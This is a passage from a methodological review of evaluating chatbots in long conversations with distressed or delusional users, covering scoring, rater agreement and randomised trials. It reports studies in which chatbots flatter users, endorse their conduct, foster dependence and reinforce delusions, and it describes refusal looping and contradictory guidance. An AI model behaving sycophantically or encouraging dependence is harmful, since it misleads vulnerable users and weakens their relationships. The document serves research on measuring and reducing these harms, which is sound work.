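"Never" means only that the event did not happen within 30 days. Statisticians call such cases censored, and leaving them out would be a mistake. Suppose one model fails at turn 5 in all ten of its conversations, while another fails at turn 5 in one conversation and does not fail in the other nine. If the censored conversations are left out, both models fail at turn 5 on average. Sterna and colleagues kept the censored cases by ranking the models and placing those that never reached the milestone last.

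An S-shaped curve was also fitted to each model's ratings. Claude Opus 4.1's ratings changed almost all at once on day 21, while those of the GPT-5.1 models changed gradually. The curve explained only 7% of the variation for Claude Opus 3, because that model alternated between naive and clinical replies, a pattern that no single date or slope describes well. Each model was run only once, so another run might have given different dates.

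### How a score creates or hides an interaction

If a conversation has six independent replies, and distressed users raise each model's chance of a bad reply by 10 percentage points, the results are as follows.

| | Calm users | Distressed users | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, share of bad replies | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Model B, share of bad replies | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Model A, conversations with any bad reply | 47% | 74% | 27 points |
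| Model B, conversations with any bad reply | 98% | 99.6% | 1 point |

Scoring conversations by whether they contain any bad reply produces an interaction of about 26 points between model and user, which is absent when they are scored by the share of bad replies. The interaction appears because model B already gave at least one bad reply in nearly every conversation, so its rate could barely rise.

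This ceiling appears in real data. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, had simulated users defend questionable behaviour, such as stealing from a shop, to five chatbots. In half of the 2,980 conversations, the users' emotions also escalated in planned stages. Escalation raised the share of conversations with at least one breakdown from 64% to 77% for GPT-4o, but only from 96.6% to 97.0% for a small model tuned for empathy. The score can't show whether the small model coped equally well with both kinds of user or went from one breakdown per conversation to four.

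The choice of score also changes the size of an interaction in Aquilina and colleagues' comparison of delusional users with users who were only distressed. OLMo referred users to help at least once in the last four turns in 66% of conversations with distressed users and 22% of those with delusional users, a drop of 44 points. Qwen's rate dropped by 26 points, from 37% to 11%, so the interaction was 18 points. If every reply counts separately, OLMo's rate dropped by 30 points and Qwen's by 24, and the interaction was only 6 points.

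The right score depends on the harm. One reply that explains a suicide method may be enough to kill someone, so the most important measure is whether any such reply occurs. A delusion can grow through repeated agreement, so researchers need to measure the share of bad replies and how it changes during the conversation. A score for "any bad reply" also rises with the length of the conversation. At a constant failure rate of 2% per reply, 33% of conversations with 20 replies contain a failure, compared with 98% of those with 200. Researchers should therefore choose the score before they see the results, and publish the scores for each turn so that others can calculate the other measures.

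### Failures spread over several replies

All of these scores miss some failures because no single reply contains them. Deng and colleagues list eight kinds of breakdown in three groups. Affective misalignments are failures to respond to the user's emotions, ethical guidance failures are weak or contradictory moral advice, and the third group sacrifices empathy for ethical clarity or the reverse. Several kinds, such as abstract moralising that ignores the user's situation, are visible in one reply, but others appear only across two or more. In "refusal looping", the chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word while the user grows angrier, although the refusal might have been fine the first time. In "inconsistent guidance", a chatbot says that an act is no big deal, two turns later insists that the user take full responsibility, and finally offers to apologise to the shop manager in the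 user's place.

A judge that sees the whole conversation may still not penalise such patterns. When GPT-4o rated the chatbots, including itself, for qualities such as empathy and ethical guidance, it gave itself an average of 7.79 out of 10 for single replies and 7.82 for whole conversations. Yet a Gemini model that looked for breakdowns found at least one in most of GPT-4o's conversations. A judge probably needs a description of the pattern as well as the full text.

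*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with 809 criteria, ten models and 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns, where a turn is a message and its reply. An LLM judge read each finished conversation and decided whether it showed one specified behaviour. The criteria included rules for resolving conflicting evidence, because a model can do something early in a conversation and contradict it later.

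In one conversation, a user choosing between two jobs asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help, and the model offered a balanced way to compare them. When the user grew frustrated and demanded an answer, it told them to turn down the offer. When challenged, it admitted it had been too certain and returned to the trade-offs. A judge who saw only the last reply would have missed the failure, while a single verdict on the whole conversation would not have shown that the model recovered. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues recommend recording when a failure first appears and whether the model corrects it.

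The researchers' main result also depends on how they score conversations. Models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant conversations but avoided harmful ones in only 53.1%. One good reply can be enough to pass a test for a desirable behaviour, while one bad reply can be enough to fail a test for avoiding a harmful one. If good and bad behaviour each appeared independently in 20% of replies, a model would show the good behaviour at least once in 74% of six-reply conversations but avoid the bad behaviour throughout in only 26%. The researchers caution that the gap in their results does not prove that avoiding harm is harder.

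### Why 1,000 turns are not 1,000 observations

Turns in the same conversation share a user, a subject and a history, and each reply influences the next. Knowing that one reply was bad therefore helps predict whether the others were bad too.

Across conversations with distressed users who had no delusions, OLMo directed the user to help in 42% of its replies in the last four turns. If the replies had been independent, 1 − 0.58⁴, or 89%, of conversations would have had at least one referral in those turns. The actual figure was 66%, so the referrals were concentrated in some conversations and absent from others.

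*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of clustering using automatic detectors for eight risky behaviours, such as claiming to be conscious or presenting the chatbot as better than human company. In the *DelusionEval* conversations, these behaviours persisted from one reply to the next far more often than they would if replies were independent. This may overstate how persistent they usually are, because Moore and colleagues chose those conversations for their high concentration of harmful replies.

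To see how much information dependent turns contain, researchers can calculate the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of turns in each conversation, and r, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike two turns are when they come from the same conversation. It is 0 if they are no more alike than turns from different conversations and 1 if they are always the same. With 20 turns and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is

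1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7

A test with 50 such conversations has 1,000 turns, but they provide only as much information as about 149 independent turns (1,000 ÷ 6.7). If 30% of the replies are bad, a researcher who treats the turns as independent will report a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, when it should be about 7.

Making conversations longer barely increases the effective sample size. Doubling the length to 40 turns raises it from 149 to 157, while doubling the number of conversations raises it to 299. Researchers still need long conversations to study what happens late in a chat, but they need many of them.

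The formula assumes that every pair of turns in a conversation is equally similar, although neighbouring turns are usually more alike than distant ones. It applies to averages and to comparisons between conversations. Comparing early with late replies in the same conversation can be more precise than the formula implies, because whatever makes that conversation unusual affects both.

### Random effects for personas and conversations

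Simulated conversations often have a second layer of dependence, because the same persona takes part in many of them. Aquilina and colleagues allowed for both layers with random effects. For a referral to help, their statistical model has the form

log-odds = fixed effects + pᵢ + cⱼ

The fixed effects are the factors the study compares, such as the chatbot, the level of distress and the presence of a delusion. The term pᵢ raises or lowers the odds in every conversation with persona i, who may, for example, be unusually open about being in danger. The term cⱼ does the same for all turns in conversation j. The analysis estimates how widely these terms vary and accounts for that variation when calculating the uncertainty of the fixed effects.

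These terms shift a whole conversation up or down by a constant amount. They do not capture differences in how fast conversations deteriorate or in how much a delusion matters for each persona. If such differences are large, the average effect will look more certain than it is. Researchers can model them with random slopes, but estimating these well takes more personas and conversations.

Some studies used simpler solutions. Kirgis and colleagues averaged each conversation and based their margins of error on the variation between conversations. Sterna and colleagues treated each model's 30-day exchange as one observation, which left them with 15 observations instead of 449 rated replies. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) analysed 207,443 chatbot messages and grouped them by participant. There were only 19 participants, so the data contain little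 information about how people differ.

### How well coders and judges agree

All these calculations start from a judgement that a reply was good or bad. Researchers check such judgements by having several people, or people and an LLM judge, score the same replies and comparing the scores. The main studies of delusion and distress report very different levels of agreement.

| Study | Who is compared | Statistic | Result |
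|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholls and colleagues | Human coders | Intraclass correlation | .86 |
| Aquilina and colleagues, safety | People and LLM judge | Krippendorff's alpha | .72 to .82 |
| Aquilina and colleagues, empathy | People and LLM judge | Krippendorff's alpha | .31 to .55 |
| Moore and colleagues | People and LLM judge | Kappa | .566 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Two human graders | Pearson correlation | .41 |

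It would be wrong to conclude that Nicholls and colleagues' coders were twice as reliable as Kirgis and colleagues' graders, because the statistics measure different things. A Pearson correlation shows whether two people's scores rise and fall together. If one grader always gives a point more than the other, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though they never agree. Kappa and alpha measure agreement beyond what chance would produce:

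κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The judge in *DelusionEval* matched human labels 77.9% of the time. The kappa was .566, which implies that the two would agree about 49% of the time by chance.

Kappa can be low even when people nearly always agree. Deng and colleagues asked three people to review the Gemini model's breakdown labels. The majority approved 92% of them, but kappa among the three was only .26. Suppose two reviewers each approve 92% of labels. They would agree 85% of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 89% gives a kappa of .25. If each approved half the labels, the same 89% would give a kappa of .78. The low kappa is therefore compatible with good labels, but the high approval rate is not strong evidence that the labels are good, because the reviewers saw them before making their own judgements.

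An intraclass correlation can describe the reliability of one rater or of the average of several, which is more reliable because individual errors partly cancel out. For the same ratings, Sterna and colleagues report an alpha of .761 and an intraclass correlation of .948 for the average of their four raters. When Deng and colleagues' three annotators rated whole conversations, their reliability as a group was about .70, which corresponds to roughly .44 for one annotator.

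Measured agreement between two graders depends on the statistic used, even when they score the same replies. For delusion reinforcement, Kirgis and colleagues' graders had a Pearson correlation of .37, a rank correlation of .56 and a kappa of .48. Agreement also varied by behaviour, with a kappa of .73 for referrals to help, which are easy to spot, but .13 for harmful advice.

Low agreement between people and an LLM judge doesn't necessarily mean the judge is worse than a person. When Aquilina and colleagues' annotators rated whether a reply validated the user's emotions, their agreement was only .40 with each other and .55 with the judge. Kirgis and colleagues' graders also agreed more with GPT-5 than with each other. Adding more judges may not help. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) found that a single judge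 did slightly better than a panel on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis.

### What scoring errors do to the results

Random scoring errors usually make an interaction look smaller. If a judge catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, a true interaction of 56 percentage points is measured as 39. Errors that depend on the kind of conversation are more dangerous. A judge that overlooks bad replies mainly when the user is delusional can hide a real interaction or create a false one.

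Aquilina and colleagues rescored their conversations with a second judge model to check how much the choice of judge mattered. With the original Qwen judge, a delusion multiplied the odds of a referral by 1.62 when distress was mild. In the crisis phase, this odds ratio was multiplied by an interaction factor of 0.39, which reduced it to 0.63, so delusional users were less likely than other users to get a referral. With a Llama judge, the interaction factor was 0.72. Both judges' referral scores agreed well with people's, at .82 and .86, and the interaction had the same direction with both, but on the log-odds scale it was only about a third as strong with the Llama judge.

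Measures of timing and recovery are especially sensitive to missed failures. The best of Akpinar and colleagues' detectors found 76% of the behaviours that a human had labelled. If its misses were independent, it would catch every reply in a run of five bad ones only 25% of the time (0.76⁵). Otherwise, the failure would seem to start late, end early or stop partway through, which could look like a recovery. False alarms mainly affect the measure of whether a conversation contains any bad reply, since one false alarm is enough to mark the whole conversation as a failure.

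An LLM judge can also give different verdicts on the same conversation. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran theirs three times on 240 conversations, it gave the same verdict all three times for 82.5% of them. Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs reduces this kind of error, but not a bias that appears in every run.

### How much of the conversation a judge should see

Aquilina and colleagues gave their judge up to three earlier turns, while *DelusionEval* gave its judge all the earlier messages in the same stretch of the conversation. Akpinar and colleagues' detectors don't need the user's messages, which protects privacy and saves money.

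A judge that sees too little of the conversation can misread a reply. For example, "Yes, tonight is the right time" is harmless if the user wants to call a friend, but dangerous if they announced a suicide plan ten turns earlier. Such a judge also can't detect contradictions between turns or repeated refusals.

Showing a judge too much context causes other errors. If earlier bad replies make the judge harsher on later ones, the turns will look more dependent on each other, and the failure more persistent, than they are. If the judge can also see later turns, hindsight may affect its scores. An answer about sleeping pills at turn 3 looks reckless to someone who knows that the user mentions suicide at turn 12, although the chatbot couldn't have known.

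A reasonable compromise is to score each reply using only the conversation up to that point, then have a separate judge read the whole conversation for patterns. Researchers could also rescore a sample of replies with no history, with the previous three turns, and with the full history. If the slope of the scores across turns changes a lot with the amount of history, part of the apparent trend may come from the judge.

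### What counts as a good reply

Better statistics cannot settle a disagreement about what a chatbot should do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies about mental health using the same detailed instructions. They agreed little, with intraclass correlations of .09 to .30. Interviews showed that each had a coherent clinical philosophy, which led them to rate the same reply differently.

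Clinicians agreed much more in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, where reliability was about .77 among clinicians and .76 with an LLM judge included. The criteria were concrete, such as whether the chatbot gave a 24-hour crisis line. Clear definitions can greatly improve agreement. Sterna and colleagues' raters at first hardly agreed on whether a model had told the user to stop chatting and seek help (alpha = .17). After the researchers split this into advice to see a professional and advice to use the chatbot less, two coders agreed on the latter 95% of the time. Even then, people who agree on whether a reply meets a rule may disagree about whether the rule is right.

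Claude Haiku 4.5 scored best of the 15 models in the 30-day test on time to first clinical framing. But Sterna and colleagues describe its behaviour as premature medicalisation, because on day 3 it treated mild, unusual experiences as a clinical problem and immediately advised the man to step back from the chatbot. GPT-5.1 took longer to introduce a clinical framing, stayed warm and supportive, and never advised him to use it less. Clinicians might disagree about which approach is better, since Haiku's could drive away someone who has nobody else to talk to and GPT-5.1's could lead him to use the chatbot as a substitute for treatment. The test can't settle this, because no real patient received either set of replies.

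Aquilina and colleagues use a standard from psychiatry, non-collusive empathy, which means acknowledging someone's distress without agreeing with the delusion. Many clinicians would accept this standard, but it doesn't specify how firmly or how soon to challenge the delusion. It is also hard to measure, since agreement on the empathy ratings was so low.

Averaging scores from experts with different philosophies can hide an interaction. Suppose one psychiatrist rewards firm challenges to a delusion and another rewards keeping the user engaged. If a model becomes firmer with delusional users, the first psychiatrist's score goes up and the second's goes down, so the average may not change. Researchers can avoid this by scoring warmth, challenge and referral separately, and by checking whether each expert's standard gives the same comparison between models.

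## Experiments with real people

Scoring a chatbot's replies doesn't measure their effect on users, who may ignore a correct answer, misread it or never ask the right question. To measure that effect, researchers have to assign people to different chatbots at random and ask them afterward what they believe, feel or intend to do. Several teams ran such trials from 2024 to 2026, mostly with members of the general public rather than people who were becoming delusional.

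### The medical trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a trial that compared models on their own with people who used the same models. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. The five levels ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

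The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or a control group with no chatbot. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario they chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

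| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer names one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

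The control group, who had no chatbot, were better at naming a relevant condition, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. On the level of care, none of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group. Overall, 43% of answers were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

On its own, GPT-4o chose the right level of care 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3. Neither model's users made detectably better decisions than people with no chatbot, although someone choosing between the models based on their solo accuracy would have expected GPT-4o's users to do better than Llama 3's.

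### Where the information was lost

GPT-4o's figures show two losses of roughly equal size. Between the model alone and the model in conversation, the rate fell by

94.7 − 65.7 = 29 points

and between the conversation and the participant's final answer, it fell by at least

65.7 − 34.5 = 31 points

Participants caused part of the first loss by leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Two people with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers treat this as inconsistency, but only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning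 sign.

The first loss may also be due to a difference in what the models were asked. In the tests without participants, the researchers asked them to list conditions, whereas a participant might only ask what to do.

The second loss happened after the model had given the right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants did little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

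The weights were the same with and without participants, so the drop in performance depended on what people wrote and how they used the replies. But a better model might have prevented some of the drop by asking about missing symptoms, as doctors do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper proposes testing whether models ask the key questions before they give advice. This is a skill of the model itself, but a test that supplies every symptom in the first message can't measure it.

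### Simulated patients and newer trials

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, much better than people did. They were also too uniform, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Their success on a scenario only weakly predicted people's choice of care and did not predict whether people would name a relevant condition.

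Models' scores on exam questions were also a poor predictor of how well users would do. In several cases, a model correctly answered more than 80% of the medical licensing exam questions related to a scenario, but fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on that scenario.

The simulator was a simple prompt, and more realistic simulated users might have predicted people's results better. The participants were also acting out symptoms from written scenarios, such as a headache. Bean and colleagues chose this design to limit the risk to participants, and acknowledge that it left out the urgency and stress of real illness.

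The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are now old. Newer models know more medicine, but lack of knowledge was not the main problem in naming conditions, since the old models nearly always named a relevant one when they had the whole scenario. Newer models may also ask better questions and explain their answers more clearly, which could help users a lot. Only another trial with the public could show whether they do. In August 2026, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* still relied on Bean and colleagues' trial for its evidence on how patients use chatbots.

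In a newer experiment, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions made 736 paired decisions with a model's help. Their accuracy improved, but they also accepted some of the model's wrong answers. The invitation hadn't mentioned that some answers would be wrong. Doctors know which details matter, so the experiment reveals little about what information patients leave out. It does suggest that even experts have trouble telling a model's good advice from its bad advice.

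### Setting how friendly a model is

The medical trial compared finished models, which differ in many ways. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) changed one tendency in a single model. This tendency, which the paper calls relationship-seeking, includes expressing emotions, claiming lived experiences and showing interest in the user as a friend would.

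They trained a steering vector on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a more distant one, and added it to the activations at one layer of Llama 3.1 70B:

new x = x + λ × v

Here x stands for the activations, v is the vector, and λ is the dose. At λ = −1 the model is cold and formal, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at +1 it seeks a relationship most strongly.

A system prompt could also make a model friendlier, but users can talk a model out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style, such as "act more like a tool", the scores of prompted models moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while those of strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25. In a preliminary study with 297 people, participants confirmed that the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose.

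The main trial had 2,028 participants, representative of UK adults in age, gender and ethnicity. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), a type of topic (emotional matters or UK politics), and a model with or without memory of earlier sessions. In a second trial, 1,506 other people from the same pool had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

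On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the relationship-seeking settings 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. Appeal and attachment both peaked at about λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. A test of the model alone would have missed these peaks, because its behaviour became steadily more relationship-seeking as λ increased. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about λ = 0.28, not far from the peak.

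### Changes over four weeks

The friendlier models lost much of their appeal with time. After the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder models, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the friendlier models fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19, so over 19 sessions the gap closed by

19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 7 points

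Companies that choose between models on the basis of people's first reactions would therefore overestimate how much users will enjoy a friendly model later.

Attachment followed a different pattern. People with friendlier models were about 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. Sadness grew by about 1.9 points a week across all settings, and faster with friendlier models. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly be a reaction to the end of the study. Over the same period, people felt less and less understood by the model.

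After four weeks, the friendlier models had no detectable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. They did change how people thought about AI. Participants placed them 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and rated AI 11 points higher on how conscious it seemed.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants liked the model less over time but were increasingly sad to stop talking to it, a pattern the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. The share was about 4 percentage points higher among people who used a friendlier model than among those who used a colder one. "Dependency" is a strong word here, because the classification counted any decline in liking combined with any rise in sadness, however small.

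The vector changed sycophancy as well as friendliness. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, so some of the effects on people may come from the model agreeing with them rather than from its warmth.

### Randomising the model and the exposure

An experiment that randomises both a property of the model and how often people use it comes close to the design needed to answer the question. Randomising the property shows whether changing it affects people, and also randomising use shows whether that effect is there from the start or depends on repeated use.

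Let D(n) be the difference in an outcome between people with friendlier models and people with colder ones after n sessions. The part of the difference that depends on repeated use is

D(20) − D(1)

The difference was 4.5 points (5.8 − 1.3) for people's intention to seek AI companionship in future, and 4 points (4.9 − 0.9) for their belief that AI really is conscious and has feelings. In both cases, the effect of a single session was too small to distinguish from zero.

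Kirk and colleagues did not fully carry out this design, because they didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions. They did randomize λ within each trial, so each D is a causal effect. But the people in the two trials may have differed in how easily a friendly chatbot could influence them, and the researchers describe direct comparisons between the trials as non-causal. They could fix this by recruiting everyone together and randomly assigning the number of sessions too.

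Even then, the experiment wouldn't show that user and model influence each other. Advertising, for example, can change people through repetition without responding to what they say. To test for mutual influence, the researchers could have another group read someone else's conversations with the same model instead of having their own. If the readers changed as much as the users, the change would not depend on the model responding to each user personally.

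Participants clearly noticed when the model remembered them, but memory, which was randomly assigned, made little difference to most outcomes. The changes over the month therefore seem to have happened mostly in the people, and not to have depended on notes in the model's input.

A later trial supports the same conclusion. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The model had either no information about them, access to their earlier sessions or a summary of a survey they had completed. How close people felt to the model and how useful they found it changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. But everyone had five sessions, so the trial can't show how much would have changed with fewer.

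### Sycophancy in a single conversation

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how sycophancy affects people's judgement. In an experiment published in *Science*, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done and the other disapproved.

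On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted this version more and were more inclined to use it again.

In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. Sycophantic replies raised their sense of being right by 2.04 and 1.53 points and lowered their willingness to make amends by 1.45 and 1.03 points. These effects are about one and a half to three times as large as in the live conversations, so tests with imagined situations may exaggerate the effect on people discussing their own lives. The conflicts also differed between the experiments, which could explain part of the gap. Neither a friendlier tone nor being told that a human had written the reply significantly changed people's judgement.

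The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. This leaves it unclear how much of the effect comes from the sycophantic chatbot persuading people they were right, and how much from the other chatbot persuading them they were wrong.

A later experiment with 1,099 people suggests that the comparison matters. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more than a conversation with a neutral one did. It also did not make them worse at seeing the other person's side. These findings don't contradict the earlier result, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as thinking yourself right.

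### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer trial with 1,364 Americans. Some had no chatbot, and the others discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one in 12 conversations over three weeks. All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o, and the researchers changed its behaviour mainly through instructions. For the neutral chatbot, a second step also removed approving language from the replies. The model's weights stayed fixed, so the trial measured how changing the product around the model affected people.

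At the start, participants generally preferred to get emotional support from friends and family rather than from AI. By the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask the people close to them. The gap between the two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), but they did not spend less time with others.

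These are small effects on self-reported outcomes, and satisfaction with social life was an exploratory measure. Three weeks is also too short to show whether the effects would grow, fade or level off. About 16% of people in the chatbot groups did not complete all the sessions, though the share was similar for all three chatbots.

People felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks passed, although it had no memory of earlier conversations. As in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the users changed in a way that replaying a single conversation could not show. When another 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one.

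### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the first long trials. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked).

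The March 2025 draft reported that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, except when they used it heavily. This result may not hold in the paper's later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. According to an online research catalogue's summary of that version, the assigned type of chatbot and conversation had no main effects.

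The best-known finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. But the researchers did not randomise how long people used it beyond the daily minimum, so heavy use may have been a result of these problems rather than their cause.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it. The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube. In another study, texting daily with an AI companion relieved loneliness less than texting daily with a randomly chosen human, though participants had briefly met their human partners beforehand.

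Average effects can also miss the people most at risk. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. If a chatbot harmed only those users, the average in a trial of 981 people might hardly change.

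### What ethics forbids

Researchers are not allowed to randomly assign people prone to delusions to a chatbot expected to reinforce them. The harm could be severe and permanent, and participants would gain nothing from taking part. Someone losing touch with reality may also be unable to judge the risk or recognise when to stop.

This rules out the most informative part of an experiment that tests a safer and a riskier model, each with calm and delusional users. With proper safeguards, researchers can ethically measure three of the four failure rates. The fourth, for the riskier model with delusional users, is the one at issue in the lawsuits, and researchers can't calculate the statistical interaction without it. They can only make tentative estimates of that rate from simulations and chat logs.

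### What researchers can do instead

Trials with healthy volunteers are acceptable when the expected harm is small. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, so participants saw little they wouldn't see in ordinary use. The researchers also chose fairly minor conflicts to limit distress, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) restricted its sycophantic chatbots to harmless topics and used an interface built to refuse all others.

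Such trials can show that a mechanism exists in people, but not how strong it is in someone who is ill. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were larger among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI, but this offers limited reassurance because a general sample contains almost nobody in a crisis. If 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as OpenAI estimates, Kirk and colleagues' main trial would have included one or two such people.

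Researchers can study distressed people directly if they expect every chatbot in the trial to be at least as safe as what participants already use. For example, people with a history of psychosis who already use a chatbot could either continue with it or switch to a version with stronger safeguards, while clinicians follow both groups. This is justified only while there is real doubt about which option is better, which medical researchers call equipoise. One precedent is the randomised trial of a therapy chatbot that Heinz and colleagues published in 2025.

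Results from such a trial would apply to distressed users much more directly than results from healthy volunteers do. But the trial would measure only how much the safeguards improve on current products. If those products were already fairly safe, the difference might be small, even if an older model had done serious harm.

A staged approach starts with the lowest-risk experiments. Bean and colleagues recommend moving to more realistic conditions only after models succeed with written scenarios. Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and noticed that the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions in every group before the main trial.

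Companies can do something similar when they release a model they believe is safer, by randomly choosing which users get it first. Among a million users, about 700 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, or about 350 in each half. If 20% of those with the old model and 10% of those with the new one later showed worsening signs, the difference would be clear. The company would have to identify these users from messages they wrote before the change, because the new model might affect who shows signs. This approach reaches distressed users in real life, but only the company can use it, and its logs contain only what people write, which is not a direct measure of how they are.

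Monitoring can limit the harm in these trials. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers, and people used it only for technical problems. Such a button might not protect someone with a growing delusion, who may feel that the conversation is going well. Cheng and colleagues' participants, after all, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more. Trials with vulnerable people would therefore need clinicians to follow the conversations and decide in advance when they will step in. If they step in early, the researchers would see the first signs of a delusional spiral but not how it would have ended.
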